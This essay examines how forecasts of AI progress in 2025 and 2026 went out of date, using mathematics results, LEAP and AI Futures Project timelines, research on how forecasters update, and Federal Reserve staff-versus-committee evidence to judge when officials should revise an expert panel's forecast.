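In May 2026, AI disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. One mathematician wrote in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) that they would have recommended the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation. No earlier AI proof had come close to that standard. The mathematician also bet that progress would not level off soon.

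Over the next three months, papers appeared in which AI had helped settle older and older questions: a 1974 problem of Paul Erdős in June, the Lindenstrauss retraction problem of 1964 in July and Borsuk's problem of 1933 in August. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) lists 717 open problems in papers that made substantive use of AI, of which 103 were still open and 93 partly resolved. The list can't measure AI's success rate, because mathematicians seldom write papers about attempts that made no progress.

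Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked for almost a year, with heavy use of AI, on problems related to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow (Willison, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). They had a breakthrough on 15 August but kept it private. On 1 September, people at OpenAI heard a rumour that somebody had resolved two Millennium problems, and they set an unreleased model to work on all six that remained. It had a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 5 September, after about 88 hours. OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) on 8 September, with a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

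By October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds more important open problems. On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof-checkers. Also on 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster published a stronger result on Navier–Stokes than OpenAI's.

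#### When a revision was warranted

Suppose a ministry had used LEAP's 20% as its estimate of the chance that AI would produce a solution to a Millennium problem by the end of 2030. The disproof in May justified raising that estimate. In the reasons LEAP published, one expert with a low forecast had written that AI could apply known techniques but that its results would be very easy for top mathematicians. The disproof was fit for the *Annals*, which directly contradicted that claim. If such a proof was three times as likely in a world where AI would solve a Millennium problem by 2030 as in one where it wouldn't, the estimate should have risen to 43%.

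A forecast of 90% in May would have been hard to defend because it would have rested on one result. Even the mathematician who bet on further progress acknowledged that AI might not yet be able to find proofs that need a long series of separate ideas. The ratio of three is also easier to choose in hindsight, though the mathematician's bet shows that at least one well-placed person read the evidence this way at the time.

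The results from June to August justified raising the forecast again, but not separately for each paper. Counting three more results as independent evidence, each as strong as the first, would have raised the forecast from 43% to 95%. But a few closely related OpenAI models deserved most of the credit, so the papers were largely repeated evidence that those models were good at mathematics. Treating the three results as a single piece of evidence, twice as likely to appear if a solution was coming as if one was not, would have given a forecast of 60% by the end of August.

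On 1 September, only people who had heard the rumour had grounds for a much higher forecast, and even they were unsure. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying of the six problems, "We didn't expect it to solve any." OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing anyway, a good example of acting on a low probability without first raising the estimate.

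The ministry's question was answered on 8 September. By then the survey median of 2054 was also no longer usable, and probably had not been for some time. The May result may already have made it unusable, if "such as a Millennium problem" covers other famous problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

#### The same news and LEAP's actual question

LEAP's question was narrower than the ministry's. According to Murphy and colleagues, it resolves "yes" only if the Clay Institute credibly reports that AI, or people with substantial help from AI, found a solution. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* shows how much resolution rules can affect a forecast. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, had read Clay's rules, under which a solution counts only after publication in a qualifying outlet,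 general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. He gave 2% for 2027, a number that was low almost entirely because of those rules, and 40% for 2030.

Many forecasters who gave low probabilities made the same point about the two-year wait, while others seem to have thought only about mathematics. The panel's 10% for 2027 therefore combines answers to two questions, and a ministry that quoted it as a forecast of what AI could do was already misreading it in 2025.

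In September 2026 OpenAI said its AI agents had solved a Millennium Prize problem, but the forecast question depends on whether the Clay Mathematics Institute recognizes a solution by the end of 2027. Even if Clay's two-year waiting period began the day OpenAI released the proof, it would end in September 2028, more than eight months after the deadline. The question could still resolve "yes" if Clay reports that a solution exists before it is ready to award a prize, but TekCrispy's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved a Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) noted the day after the announcement that Clay hadn't accepted the proof. An official who raised the 2027 forecast from 10% to 100% would be betting that Clay will report a solution before the deadline. If the question resolves "no", that change would worsen the Brier score from 0.01 to 1.

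The 2030 forecast should have risen a lot, since Clay would have more than two years to spare, but not to 100%, because Clay took over seven years to recognise the one earlier solution. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis then gave Clay a second candidate. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) names two bodies that endorsed the proof within a day, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative. Such quick checking is a reason to expect less delay than last time. But the same delays could affect both proofs, so the second raises the chance of recognition by less than it would if their delays were independent.

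The Riemann proof mattered more for a ministry interested in what AI will do next. The problem had been on OpenAI's list in September, and the model hadn't solved it. Alpöge and Claude solved it eleven weeks later, so anyone who had taken the September failure as a sign that the problem would remain unsolved for years had to revise their forecast again.

### How long each question waits

LEAP runs monthly rounds, but if it asks about a subject only once a year, its forecasts of that subject are annual. It asks five or six questions a month, or about 66 a year. If it repeated every question each quarter, it could follow only about 16.

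Publication adds to the delay. LEAP's Millennium round closed on 15 September 2025, and the results came out eight weeks later, on 10 November. If LEAP repeated the round every year with the same delay, the latest available forecast would be between two and fourteen months old, and eight months old on average. OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof a week before the first anniversary of the round's close, so even a repeat on the same dates would have closed after the proof was out.

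The first question LEAP repeated was about AI's overall impact by 2040. After nine months, the experts' average forecast had risen by only 0.20 levels and the superforecasters' by 0.39. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 15% of the 264 participants who answered both times raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one. Most of the changes cancelled out, so asking every month would probably have recorded many individual changes but very little change in the panel's view.

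The small change doesn't show that long-range forecasts stay up to date, because the panel may have been wrong to move so little. LEAP will never resolve this question, because its organisers consider the answer inherently subjective. The repeat survey also closed on 11 May 2026, before the summer's results in mathematics.

A better schedule would depend on how quickly the right forecast for each question changes. In the earlier example, the right forecast typically shifts by 0.4 doublings in a month, and shifts in different months are independent, so the typical shift after n months is 0.4 × √n. A ministry that can tolerate a forecast that is off by about 0.7 doublings should therefore ask the panel again after three months. For a quantity whose forecast typically shifts by 0.1 doublings a month, it could wait about four years. FrontierMath scores rose by 54 percentage points in under nine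 months, so a yearly forecast of them is of little use by the time the next one arrives.

### Reasons to distrust the record

One objection to overriding forecasts is that early results make even good forecasters look slow. AI can beat a 2030 forecast in 2026, but nobody can show that the forecast was too high until 2030 is over. Suppose a perfectly calibrated panel gives each of 100 events a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by the end of 2030. About ten will happen by the end of 2026, so anyone who looks only at resolved forecasts will find ten that seem too slow and none that seem too fast. A fair test of whether the panel was too slow is whether more than ten events have happened by then.

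This affects some of the evidence above. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament predicted the year in which AI would win Olympiad gold, so that question could resolve in 2025 only because AI had done it. Without that question, the average probability given to the AI outcomes rises from 25% to 30% for the experts and from 10% to 12% for the superforecasters, which is still low. The objection applies more strongly to LEAP's FrontierMath forecast, because it is one of many forecasts for 2030 and most of them are still open. But AI clearly exceeded 75%, reaching a score that fewer than a quarter of the experts had expected even by 2030.

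The AI Digest survey avoids the problem because every question had the same deadline and forecasts could turn out too high or too low. Its median forecasts were clearly too low on Cybench, OSWorld and revenue, and too high on SWE-bench Verified and public concern. That suggests ordinary errors in both directions over one year, with a tendency to underestimate AI.

Forecasts that expected very fast progress have also missed. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that, on measures that could be quantified, AI had advanced at about 65% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025. That figure was later revised to about 75%. An official who had replaced a panel's forecast with the scenario's would have overestimated progress on average, though not revenue. The scenario had the leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026,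 and Todd puts Anthropic at about $65 billion.

Benchmarks may also exaggerate how quickly forecasts go out of date. Organisers like to ask about tests on which AI has room to improve, and companies train their models to do well on the popular ones. FrontierMath's designers also keep a list of 49 research problems that nobody had solved. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that AI had solved ten of them by autumn 2026, five alone and five with human help. That is astonishing by the standards of 2025, but 20% is still far below 94%. A ministry that wants to know about research should ask its panel about problems like these, and shouldn't assume that a forecast about them has gone out of date as quickly as one about the benchmark.

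Economic forecasts seem to age more slowly still. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives said AI had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. Todd also notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. Deferring to an old forecast on these questions has done almost no harm so far.

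AI companies' revenue is an economic measure too, however, and forecasters underestimated it as badly as any benchmark. Their forecasts of AI use at work fell somewhere in between. Most LEAP members expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. To judge how fast an economic forecast will age, a ministry has to ask whether the outcome depends mainly on what AI can do and what customers will pay for, which can change in months, or on firms reorganising their work.

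Decision-makers who wait for clear evidence on slow-moving outcomes will get it late. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives, who expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. If they are right, a forecast of no effect will have been wrong for some time before the employment statistics show it.

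## Whether individuals or crowds respond better to news

Revising an out-of-date forecast improves it only if the change is about the right size. Laboratory studies have often found that people change their estimates too little in response to new evidence, while studies of financial markets have often found that investors change theirs too much. A ministry needs to know which mistake its own officials and its panel are each likely to make.

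### How accurate forecasters update

*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) is probably the largest study of how people revise real forecasts. It uses data from the four-year Good Judgment Project, which collected over 400,000 predictions on almost 500 geopolitical questions. The main analysis covers 515 people who worked alone, couldn't see others' forecasts and changed their forecast on at least ten questions. They could revise whenever they liked, and the median question stayed open for 81 days.

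The study measures how often each person changed a forecast, how large the changes were, and how often the person confirmed a forecast by entering the same number again. For example, someone who enters 25%, 25%, 45% and then 9% has made two changes, averaging 28 percentage points, and one of the four entries is a confirmation.

A surprising event could affect both how much people revised a forecast and how accurate they were on that question. Atanasov and colleagues therefore measured each person's habits on a random half of the questions and their accuracy on the other half, then repeated this with 50 different splits. The table shows the Brier scores they estimate for an untrained forecaster who is one standard deviation below or above average on one habit and average on the other two. Their Brier scale runs from 0 to 2, so these scores are twice as large as on the scale used so far. A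 forecaster with average habits would score 0.36.

| Habit | Below average | Score | Above average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts per question, without confirmations | 1.1 | 0.39 | 2.8 | 0.33 |
| Average size of a change | 10 points | 0.33 | 31 points | 0.39 |
| Share of entries that are confirmations | 1% | 0.35 | 37% | 0.37 |

Accurate forecasters updated their forecasts often and in small steps. Superforecasters made 5.1 forecasts per question with an average change of 11 points, compared with 2.0 forecasts and 20 points for the main group.

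Confirming a forecast mattered much less, and its link with accuracy was no longer statistically significant once Atanasov and colleagues controlled for scores on intelligence and knowledge tests. This result is also weak evidence against deferring to a panel, since these people were confirming their own forecasts rather than the average of 200 other people's forecasts.

### Whether small steps cause accuracy

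Small changes to a forecast were mainly a sign that the first forecast had been accurate. People who made small changes were much more accurate than others on their first forecasts, but their advantage had shrunk by the last one. People who updated often were no more accurate than others at first, but they improved over time.

Atanasov and colleagues also recalculated everyone's forecasts as if each change had been larger or smaller. The final forecasts got as much as 4% worse when the changes were shrunk by up to 30%, and 0.3% better when the changes were enlarged by 20% to 30%. So an official who wants to move a forecast from 20% to 40% can't become a better forecaster just by copying the small steps of good forecasters. A smaller change would help only if this official tends to overshoot.

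By another measure in the study, forecasters seem to have moved too much rather than too little. If someone starts at 25% and updates correctly, the squares of all their changes, including the final jump to 0% or 100%, should add up on average to 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Forecasters who made large changes exceeded this kind of benchmark by 0.074 on average, and those who made small changes by only 0.006. A poor first forecast can explain both results. Someone who starts at 5% when the evidence supports 50% may make a large change and still stop at 40%.

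An experiment within the tournament provides the best evidence that habits can be taught. The organisers randomly assigned about half the participants to an hour of training on how to start from base rates (how often similar events have happened before), combine sources and update on news. Training improved accuracy by 8% to 10%. Trained forecasters also made smaller changes to their forecasts, averaging 19 points compared with 22 for untrained forecasters, although nobody had told them to.

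Atanasov and colleagues estimate that smaller changes to forecasts account for 29% of the benefit of training, with a 95% interval from 9% to 55%. But the organisers randomised the training, not the size of the changes. People who learn to start from base rates should make better first forecasts and so have less to correct. The 29% could partly reflect those better first forecasts.

#### Fields with sudden jumps

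According to the study, small forecast revisions may not suit fields where large shifts are common, such as drug trials, in which the data arrive in a few highly informative batches. AI benchmarks look more like drug trials than like most diplomacy. Nobody knows a model's score until somebody tests it, and the record can then double in a day.

In 73% of the tournament questions that could be classified, forecasters had to predict whether something would happen by a deadline, and it didn't. They could do well on these questions by lowering the probability a little every week. On the remaining questions, the link between small changes and accuracy was about a third as strong and not statistically significant, though only 165 people had answered enough of them to be included. The link between frequent updating and accuracy was nearly as strong as before. For AI, then, the advice to review the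 evidence frequently has better support than the advice to make only small changes.

Superforecasters' record on AI should add to the doubt. Todd found that over the 18 months to October 2026, they and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. Small updates can't be the whole explanation, because superforecasters' AI forecasts were already too low in 2022. But their skill at following slow-moving events evidently didn't keep them from underestimating progress in a fast-moving field.

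### A test for reacting too much or too little

Nobody knows what the right forecast was on a given day, so economists test for over- and underreaction indirectly. They check whether a forecaster's latest revision predicts the error that remains after it:

outcome − new forecast = a + b × (new forecast − old forecast)

If people use their evidence well, their revision does not predict the remaining error, so b is zero. Suppose a is zero and a panel raises its forecast of a benchmark score from 40 to 50. If b is 0.5, the outcome will average 55, so the panel reacted too little. If b is −0.2, the outcome will average 48, so it reacted too much.

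Coibion and Gorodnichenko proposed the test in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (2015) and found widespread signs that professional forecasters' averaged predictions adjust too slowly. They estimated b at 1.2 for US inflation, meaning that when the average forecast rose by one percentage point, inflation typically came in another 1.2 points above the new forecast. Across 13 economic variables, b averaged close to 0.7.

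An average forecast can respond slowly to news because the individual forecasters respond slowly, or because each of them has seen only part of the news. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) separated these explanations by also running the test on individuals in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*. They used 22 series of forecasts for about a year ahead, drawn from two American surveys with about 40 forecasters each at a time.

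| | Averaged forecasts | Individual forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Series with b above zero (too little reaction) | 17 | 8 |
| Series with b below zero (too much reaction) | 5 | 14 |
| Statistically significant in the more common direction | 9 | 8 |

Average forecasts mostly underreacted to news, while individual forecasters mostly overreacted. But individuals underreacted on unemployment and short-term interest rates, and the average overreacted on federal government spending. Several of the 22 series measure nearly the same thing, so they don't amount to 22 independent tests. Using a model of how people form expectations, Bordalo and colleagues estimate that individuals' reactions to news are about 50% stronger than they should be.

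Random error can look like overreaction in this test. If a forecaster carelessly enters too high a number, the revision goes up and the remaining error goes down by the same amount, which pushes b below zero. Bordalo and colleagues checked for this by comparing errors in forecasts for one date with revisions to forecasts for a different date, and still found overreaction. The distinction matters less to a ministry, because officials should move the panel's forecast less than they want to whether their judgments are noisy or they overreact.

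### How hasty people can make a slow crowd

Suppose Anna and Ben both expect a benchmark score of 40. Each then learns a separate fact that should raise or lower the forecast by 10 points, with equal chances, and neither hears the other's. The actual score will be 40 plus the effects of both facts. Both overreact, moving their forecasts by 15 points instead of 10.

| Anna's fact | Ben's fact | Anna's forecast | Ben's forecast | Average | Outcome |
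|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | +10 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 60 |
| +10 | −10 | 55 | 25 | 40 | 40 |
| −10 | +10 | 25 | 55 | 40 | 40 |
| −10 | −10 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 20 |

Whenever Anna raises her forecast to 55, the outcome is 60 or 40, which is 50 on average, so she has moved 5 points too far. But when the average of the two forecasts rises to 55, the outcome is 60, so the average forecast has moved 5 points too little. In the economists' test, b is −1/3 for Anna and +1/3 for the average forecast. With ten people and ten separate facts, the average forecast would move only 15% of the way to the outcome, even though every member overreacted.

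The example depends on Anna and Ben learning different things. In the surveys that Bordalo and colleagues used, it was uncommon for more than 80% of forecasters to revise in the same direction, which suggests they were following different news. Members of an AI panel are more likely to have all read about the same new model. If Anna and Ben learn the same fact, worth 10 points, they both go to 55. Their average is then also 55, when the right answer is 50.

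This may be what happened in AI Digest's survey, where the median forecast for FrontierMath rose too far after OpenAI announced o3. So a ministry can't assume that a panel will always react too slowly. A panel is more likely to react too slowly when its members each hold different pieces of evidence, and to overreact when they have all seen the same headline.

#### What this means for an official

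An official who corrects a panel's forecast between rounds is acting alone, so they will probably overreact. In the typical series studied by Bordalo and colleagues, the median individual had a b of about −0.2. Someone with that record should keep four fifths of each change, moving a forecast from 20% to 36% instead of 40%. An official who reacts 50% too strongly should keep two thirds, moving it to 33%.

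Professional economic forecasters also get regular practice. They answer the same questions every quarter and soon learn how accurate they were. A minister who reacts to an AI announcement twice a year gets much less feedback, so two thirds is probably too high.

The test also suggests a rule that the ministry could set in advance for the weeks after a panel reports. If b for the panel's average were reliably 0.7, and the panel had just raised a forecast from 10 to 12, the ministry could add another 1.4 and plan on 13.4. But b has to be estimated from the panel's own past revisions. A question asked once a year gives only ten revisions in a decade, and LEAP's first repeated question will never resolve. Using the 0.7 from economics would be a guess, since b was close to zero for averaged forecasts of long-term interest rates.

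### Weak and strong evidence

Applying the same discount to all news may also be wrong. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, argue that people usually know which way evidence points but are unsure how much it should move them, so they treat weak evidence as stronger than it is and strong evidence as weaker. The paper reports this pattern in experiments and in data from betting and financial markets.

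Suppose an official starts with a forecast of 20%. A minor product launch should add 0.1 to the log-odds, raising the forecast to 22%, but the official adds 0.5 and goes to 29%. A confidential demonstration should add 3, raising the forecast to 83%, but the official adds only 2 and stops at 65%. A rule to keep two thirds of each change in probability would lower the 29% to 26%, closer to the correct 22%, but it would also lower the 65% to 50%, further from the correct 83%.

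To guard against this, the official can write down, before choosing a new forecast, how likely the news would have been if the event weren't coming. An impressive product launch would probably have happened anyway, but a working demonstration of the capability in question might have been almost impossible otherwise.

The o3 case fits this theory badly. The result was strong evidence about FrontierMath, but later forecasts still overshot, though they came from different people.

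### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, publishes its members' forecasts with reasons each time they change. Few other records show so clearly how well-informed individuals react to AI news. The forecasts are about three different milestones:

- An Automated Coder is an AI that the leading AI company would rather keep than its human software engineers.
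- A Superhuman AI Researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group's "AGI" forecasts refer to this.

The table gives the dates by which Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland thought a milestone had a 50% chance of arriving. The AGI figures up to January 2026 come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The others come from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

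| Date of forecast | AGI, Kokotajlo | AGI, Lifland | Automated Coder, Kokotajlo | Automated Coder, Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 | – | – |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – | – |
| July to August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 | – | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | – | – |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
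| August 2026 | – | – | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In November 2026 the group switched to forecasting the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all of them now think it will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down. In August, Kokotajlo had expected it soonest, with a 50% chance before 2029. The group now also gives a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028. Comparing the 2027 date for a researcher with Lifland's January 2030 date for a coder would misstate how far Lifland's forecast had moved, because the milestones differ.

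From February 2025, Kokotajlo moved his forecast dates later four times in a row, then earlier three times. If forecasters use their evidence well, the direction of one revision shouldn't predict the direction of the next, so long runs suggest that each step was too small. But there were only seven revisions, and if each were equally likely to go either way, at least five of the six consecutive pairs would go in the same direction about 11% of the time.

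Some of the movement in 2025 would also have happened without any news. If someone thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in any month, their median is always the same distance away, so the date gets a year later every year. That could account for up to one of the three and a half years by which Kokotajlo's date moved between January 2025 and January 2026.

Lifland also revised his forecast from 2031 to 2033, partly because the group corrected its model, and from 2033 to 2035 because of early results from a new one. An official who copied these revisions would have replaced the panel's analysis with Lifland's instead of updating it with news.

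Events played a much larger part in the April 2026 revision. METR had published a new version of its time-horizon measure, and recent models had kept up the faster trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. Because METR's measurements already included Opus 4.6, he may have counted its strength twice.

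### News that people over-read and news they under-read

Many people seem to have overreacted to a few disappointing months in 2025. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host, describes how the expected arrival of transformative AI moved much earlier after OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3. In the second half of 2025, it moved back to a later date than people had expected before those models appeared.

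The evidence for a lasting slowdown was thin. After OpenAI released GPT-5, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extrapolated a doubling time of 170 days, faster than METR's 197-day average for the whole record. On that trend, AI would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time in about four years. If a working month is 167 hours, the trend implies a starting point of roughly 26 minutes and a level of about 1.3 hours by early May 2026. METR's figure for Mythos was 3.1 hours. Within nine months, even this fairly cautious forecast had proved too slow, and people who took GPT-5 as a sign that progress was stalling were further off.

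By contrast, the AI Futures Project probably gave too little weight to surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated how much AI sped up their coding. The average estimate rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains how Kokotajlo used these estimates in August. In his simple model, the speed-up minus one doubles at a steady rate, and an Automated Coder arrives when the speed-up reaches 20 times.

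He put the current speed-up at 2 times instead of 4, because staff probably exaggerate and a METR study had found only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR itself thought was too low. He put the doubling time at 5 months. The surveys implied about 2 months, or 3.5 after a correction for the unusual strength of Mythos. The table shows how much each discount mattered, counting from mid-August 2026:

| Current speed-up | Doubling time | Automated Coder arrives |
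|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 times | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 4 times | 3.5 months | May 2027 |

It was reasonable to doubt the level of speed-up that staff reported. Discounting its growth is harder to defend, because staff who always exaggerate to the same degree would still reveal how quickly the speed-up was growing, as *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* itself points out. Kokotajlo chose 5 months partly because he deferred to Lifland and another researcher, whose impression was that growth was slower. His overall forecast of November 2027 also drew on other methods, so the discount harmed the forecast less than the table suggests.

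METR's investigation of Anthropic then made the surveys look more informative. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from it that AI had already sped up progress to 1.7 times its past rate. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. But METR's estimate was uncertain, and none of the milestones has arrived, so discounting the surveys may still turn out to have been right.

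The November revision could also be an overreaction. When the group used only the 1.7 figure in its model, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Adding an estimate of 1.2 for May made the date later, because it implied slower growth in the speed-up than the model had assumed. An official who reacts only to the newest number can overreact in the same way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks many people were correcting forecasts they should have changed months earlier, but worries that some have now gone too far. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50%.

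## What happened when officials and managers changed expert forecasts

A minister who overrides a panel changes other people's forecasts, unlike the members of the AI Futures Project, who revise their own. Judging whether such changes help requires a record of both the original and the changed forecasts. Few institutions keep one, but the US Federal Reserve and many companies that forecast their sales do.

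### The Federal Reserve's committee and its staff

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, meets eight times a year. About a week before each meeting, the Federal Reserve's staff send the members a forecast of the economy. Since 1979, the members have also made their own forecasts of inflation, unemployment and economic growth, with access to the staff's forecast. They did this twice a year until 2007 and have done it four times a year since. Until 2007, they could revise their forecasts for about a week after the meeting, which gave them up to two weeks of data that the staff lacked.

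Romer and Romer (2008), in *The FOMC versus the Staff*, tested whether the members improved on the staff between 1979 and 2001. They took the midpoint of the members' forecasts, usually after dropping the extremes, and estimated how much weight each source deserved:

outcome = a + b × staff forecast + c × committee forecast

If the committee had combined the staff's forecast perfectly with its own knowledge, b would be 0 and c would be 1. The estimates were very different:

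| | Weight on staff (b) | Weight on committee (c) | Staff's mean squared error | Committee's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 1.10 | −0.10 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Unemployment | 0.97 | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Growth | 0.25 | 0.63 | 2.10 | 1.99 |

Suppose the staff forecast inflation of 4%. With a at −0.20, the best prediction is 3.8% if the committee also forecasts 4%, and 3.7% if it forecasts 5%. So c is in effect an estimate of w, the fraction of an override worth keeping, and c was about zero for inflation and unemployment.

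The staff's inflation forecasts averaged 0.25 percentage points too high and the committee's 0.38, so on average members raised forecasts that were already too high. This added bias accounts for a little under half of the gap between the two squared errors on inflation.

The weights are uncertain because the two forecasts were usually close together. The committee's inflation forecast typically differed from the staff's by about 0.3 points. The weight of −0.10 has a 95% range of roughly −0.8 to 0.6, so members may have been right to keep half of each change. A second version of the regression, which allows for some forecasts being more reliable than others, gives a weight of −0.38 and a range whose top is about 0.1. For growth, the range is so wide that the best choice could have been to ignore the committee or to ignore the staff.

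Franses, McAleer and Legerstee (2008), in *Does the FOMC Have Expertise, and Can It Forecast?*, re-examined the same 68 sets of forecasts and judged the staff and the committee equally accurate overall. The staff were better on inflation, the committee was better on growth, and they were nearly equal on unemployment. Recent economic data also helped predict how the committee's forecasts would differ from the staff's. The researchers count this as evidence of expertise, but a committee can react consistently to recent data and still be wrong to do so.

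Matching the staff's accuracy is also a weak defence of the members' forecasts, because any member could have done that by copying the staff forecast, and the extra data should have helped them do better.

The committee improved over time. Romer and Romer split their sample at the start of 1991 and found that the committee's weight for growth rose from −0.03 to 1.74. A weight above 1 means that members had moved in the right direction but not far enough. The weight for unemployment rose from −0.66 to 0.35, though neither figure is statistically significant, and the weight for inflation stayed below zero. Each half has only about 34 forecasts, so the exact numbers are not very reliable. Romer and Romer suggest that having more economists and professional forecasters as members may have helped the committee.

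### From the forecast to the interest rate

A bad override matters more if somebody acts on it. Romer and Romer had earlier compiled a series of interest-rate changes that the committee's normal response to the staff forecast doesn't explain. When the committee forecast one percentage point more inflation than the staff, it set the interest rate about 0.3 points higher than that normal response would imply. The typical disagreement was smaller and went with an interest-rate difference of less than a tenth of a point. The link is marginally significant, and the causation could run the other way, since members who already wanted higher rates might have raised their inflation forecasts to match.

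Romer and Romer therefore read the transcripts of three meetings with unusually large disagreements over inflation. In July 1979, members expected more inflation than the staff did and kept policy tight despite high unemployment and the risk of a recession. Inflation turned out closer to the staff's forecast. In February 1982, members again expected more inflation, but they based their decision mainly on rapid growth in the money supply.

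In February 1991, committee members thought the staff's forecasts of growth and inflation were too high. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, based his view of inflation partly on conversations with companies, and argued for lower interest rates as insurance. This time inflation turned out closer to the committee's forecast. The override clearly shaped the decision at two meetings. It was wrong at the first and right at the second, when Greenspan had evidence from outside the staff's forecast.

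### Svensson's division of labour

The economist Lars Svensson proposed in 1999 that policymakers leave forecasting to their staff. The staff would estimate what each possible policy would do, and the policymakers would choose the outcome they thought best for society. Romer and Romer recommend something similar for the Federal Reserve.

The European Central Bank comes fairly close to this. Its staff publish economic projections, which its Governing Council neither endorses nor replaces with its own (Binder and Sekkel, 2023, *Central Bank Forecasting*). Council members can disagree with the projections. The Bank of England instead publishes a forecast that reflects its policy committee's views. It releases no separate staff forecast, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee improves on its staff's work. A ministry that publishes only its adjusted version of a panel's forecast creates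 the same problem.

Svensson's proposal would remove much of what policymakers now argue about. The University of Texas's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) describes an analysis of thousands of reasons that committee members gave for their preferred policies. Members disagreed mainly about how the economy works, for example, whether higher interest rates would do more to reduce inflation or to slow growth. Differences in goals or access to information mattered less.

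Romer and Romer tested forecasts of what would happen, not beliefs about what a policy would do, so their evidence supports only part of the proposal. A minister could reasonably accept a panel's forecast of AI capabilities but dispute its estimate of how much a safeguard would help. The panel may not have made that estimate, which under Svensson's division would require a separate forecast for each policy being considered.

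Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman, has proposed a less drastic reform. According to Money and Banking's *Warsh's Communications Dilemma*, he would have the Federal Reserve publish the staff's own single baseline forecast together with explicit scenarios. If an AI panel's forecasts were published this way, a minister could argue publicly that the fast scenario is more likely than the panel thinks without changing the panel's forecast.

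### Where policymakers seem to add something

Other studies are more favorable to the committee. *Evaluating FOMC forecasts* finds its growth forecasts at least as good as the staff's. Ellis and Liu found that the presidents of the regional banks added value to the staff's forecasts of the real economy, and that the governors in Washington added value to the staff's inflation forecasts. Binder and Sekkel's survey suggests that an advantage could come from members' knowledge of their own regions. Sheng found in 2015 that regional conditions partly explain the differences between members' forecasts. A regional president who talks to local employers, for example, may know about changes in hiring before they appear in the national statistics.

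Binder and Wetzel (2018), in *The FOMC versus the staff, revisited*, report that policymakers have improved on the staff's forecasts in more recent years, and that they add more value when economic conditions are bad or uncertain. In a passage quoted by the Unassuming Economist (2018), Binder and Wetzel suggest that judgement may be especially valuable when events have no close precedent.

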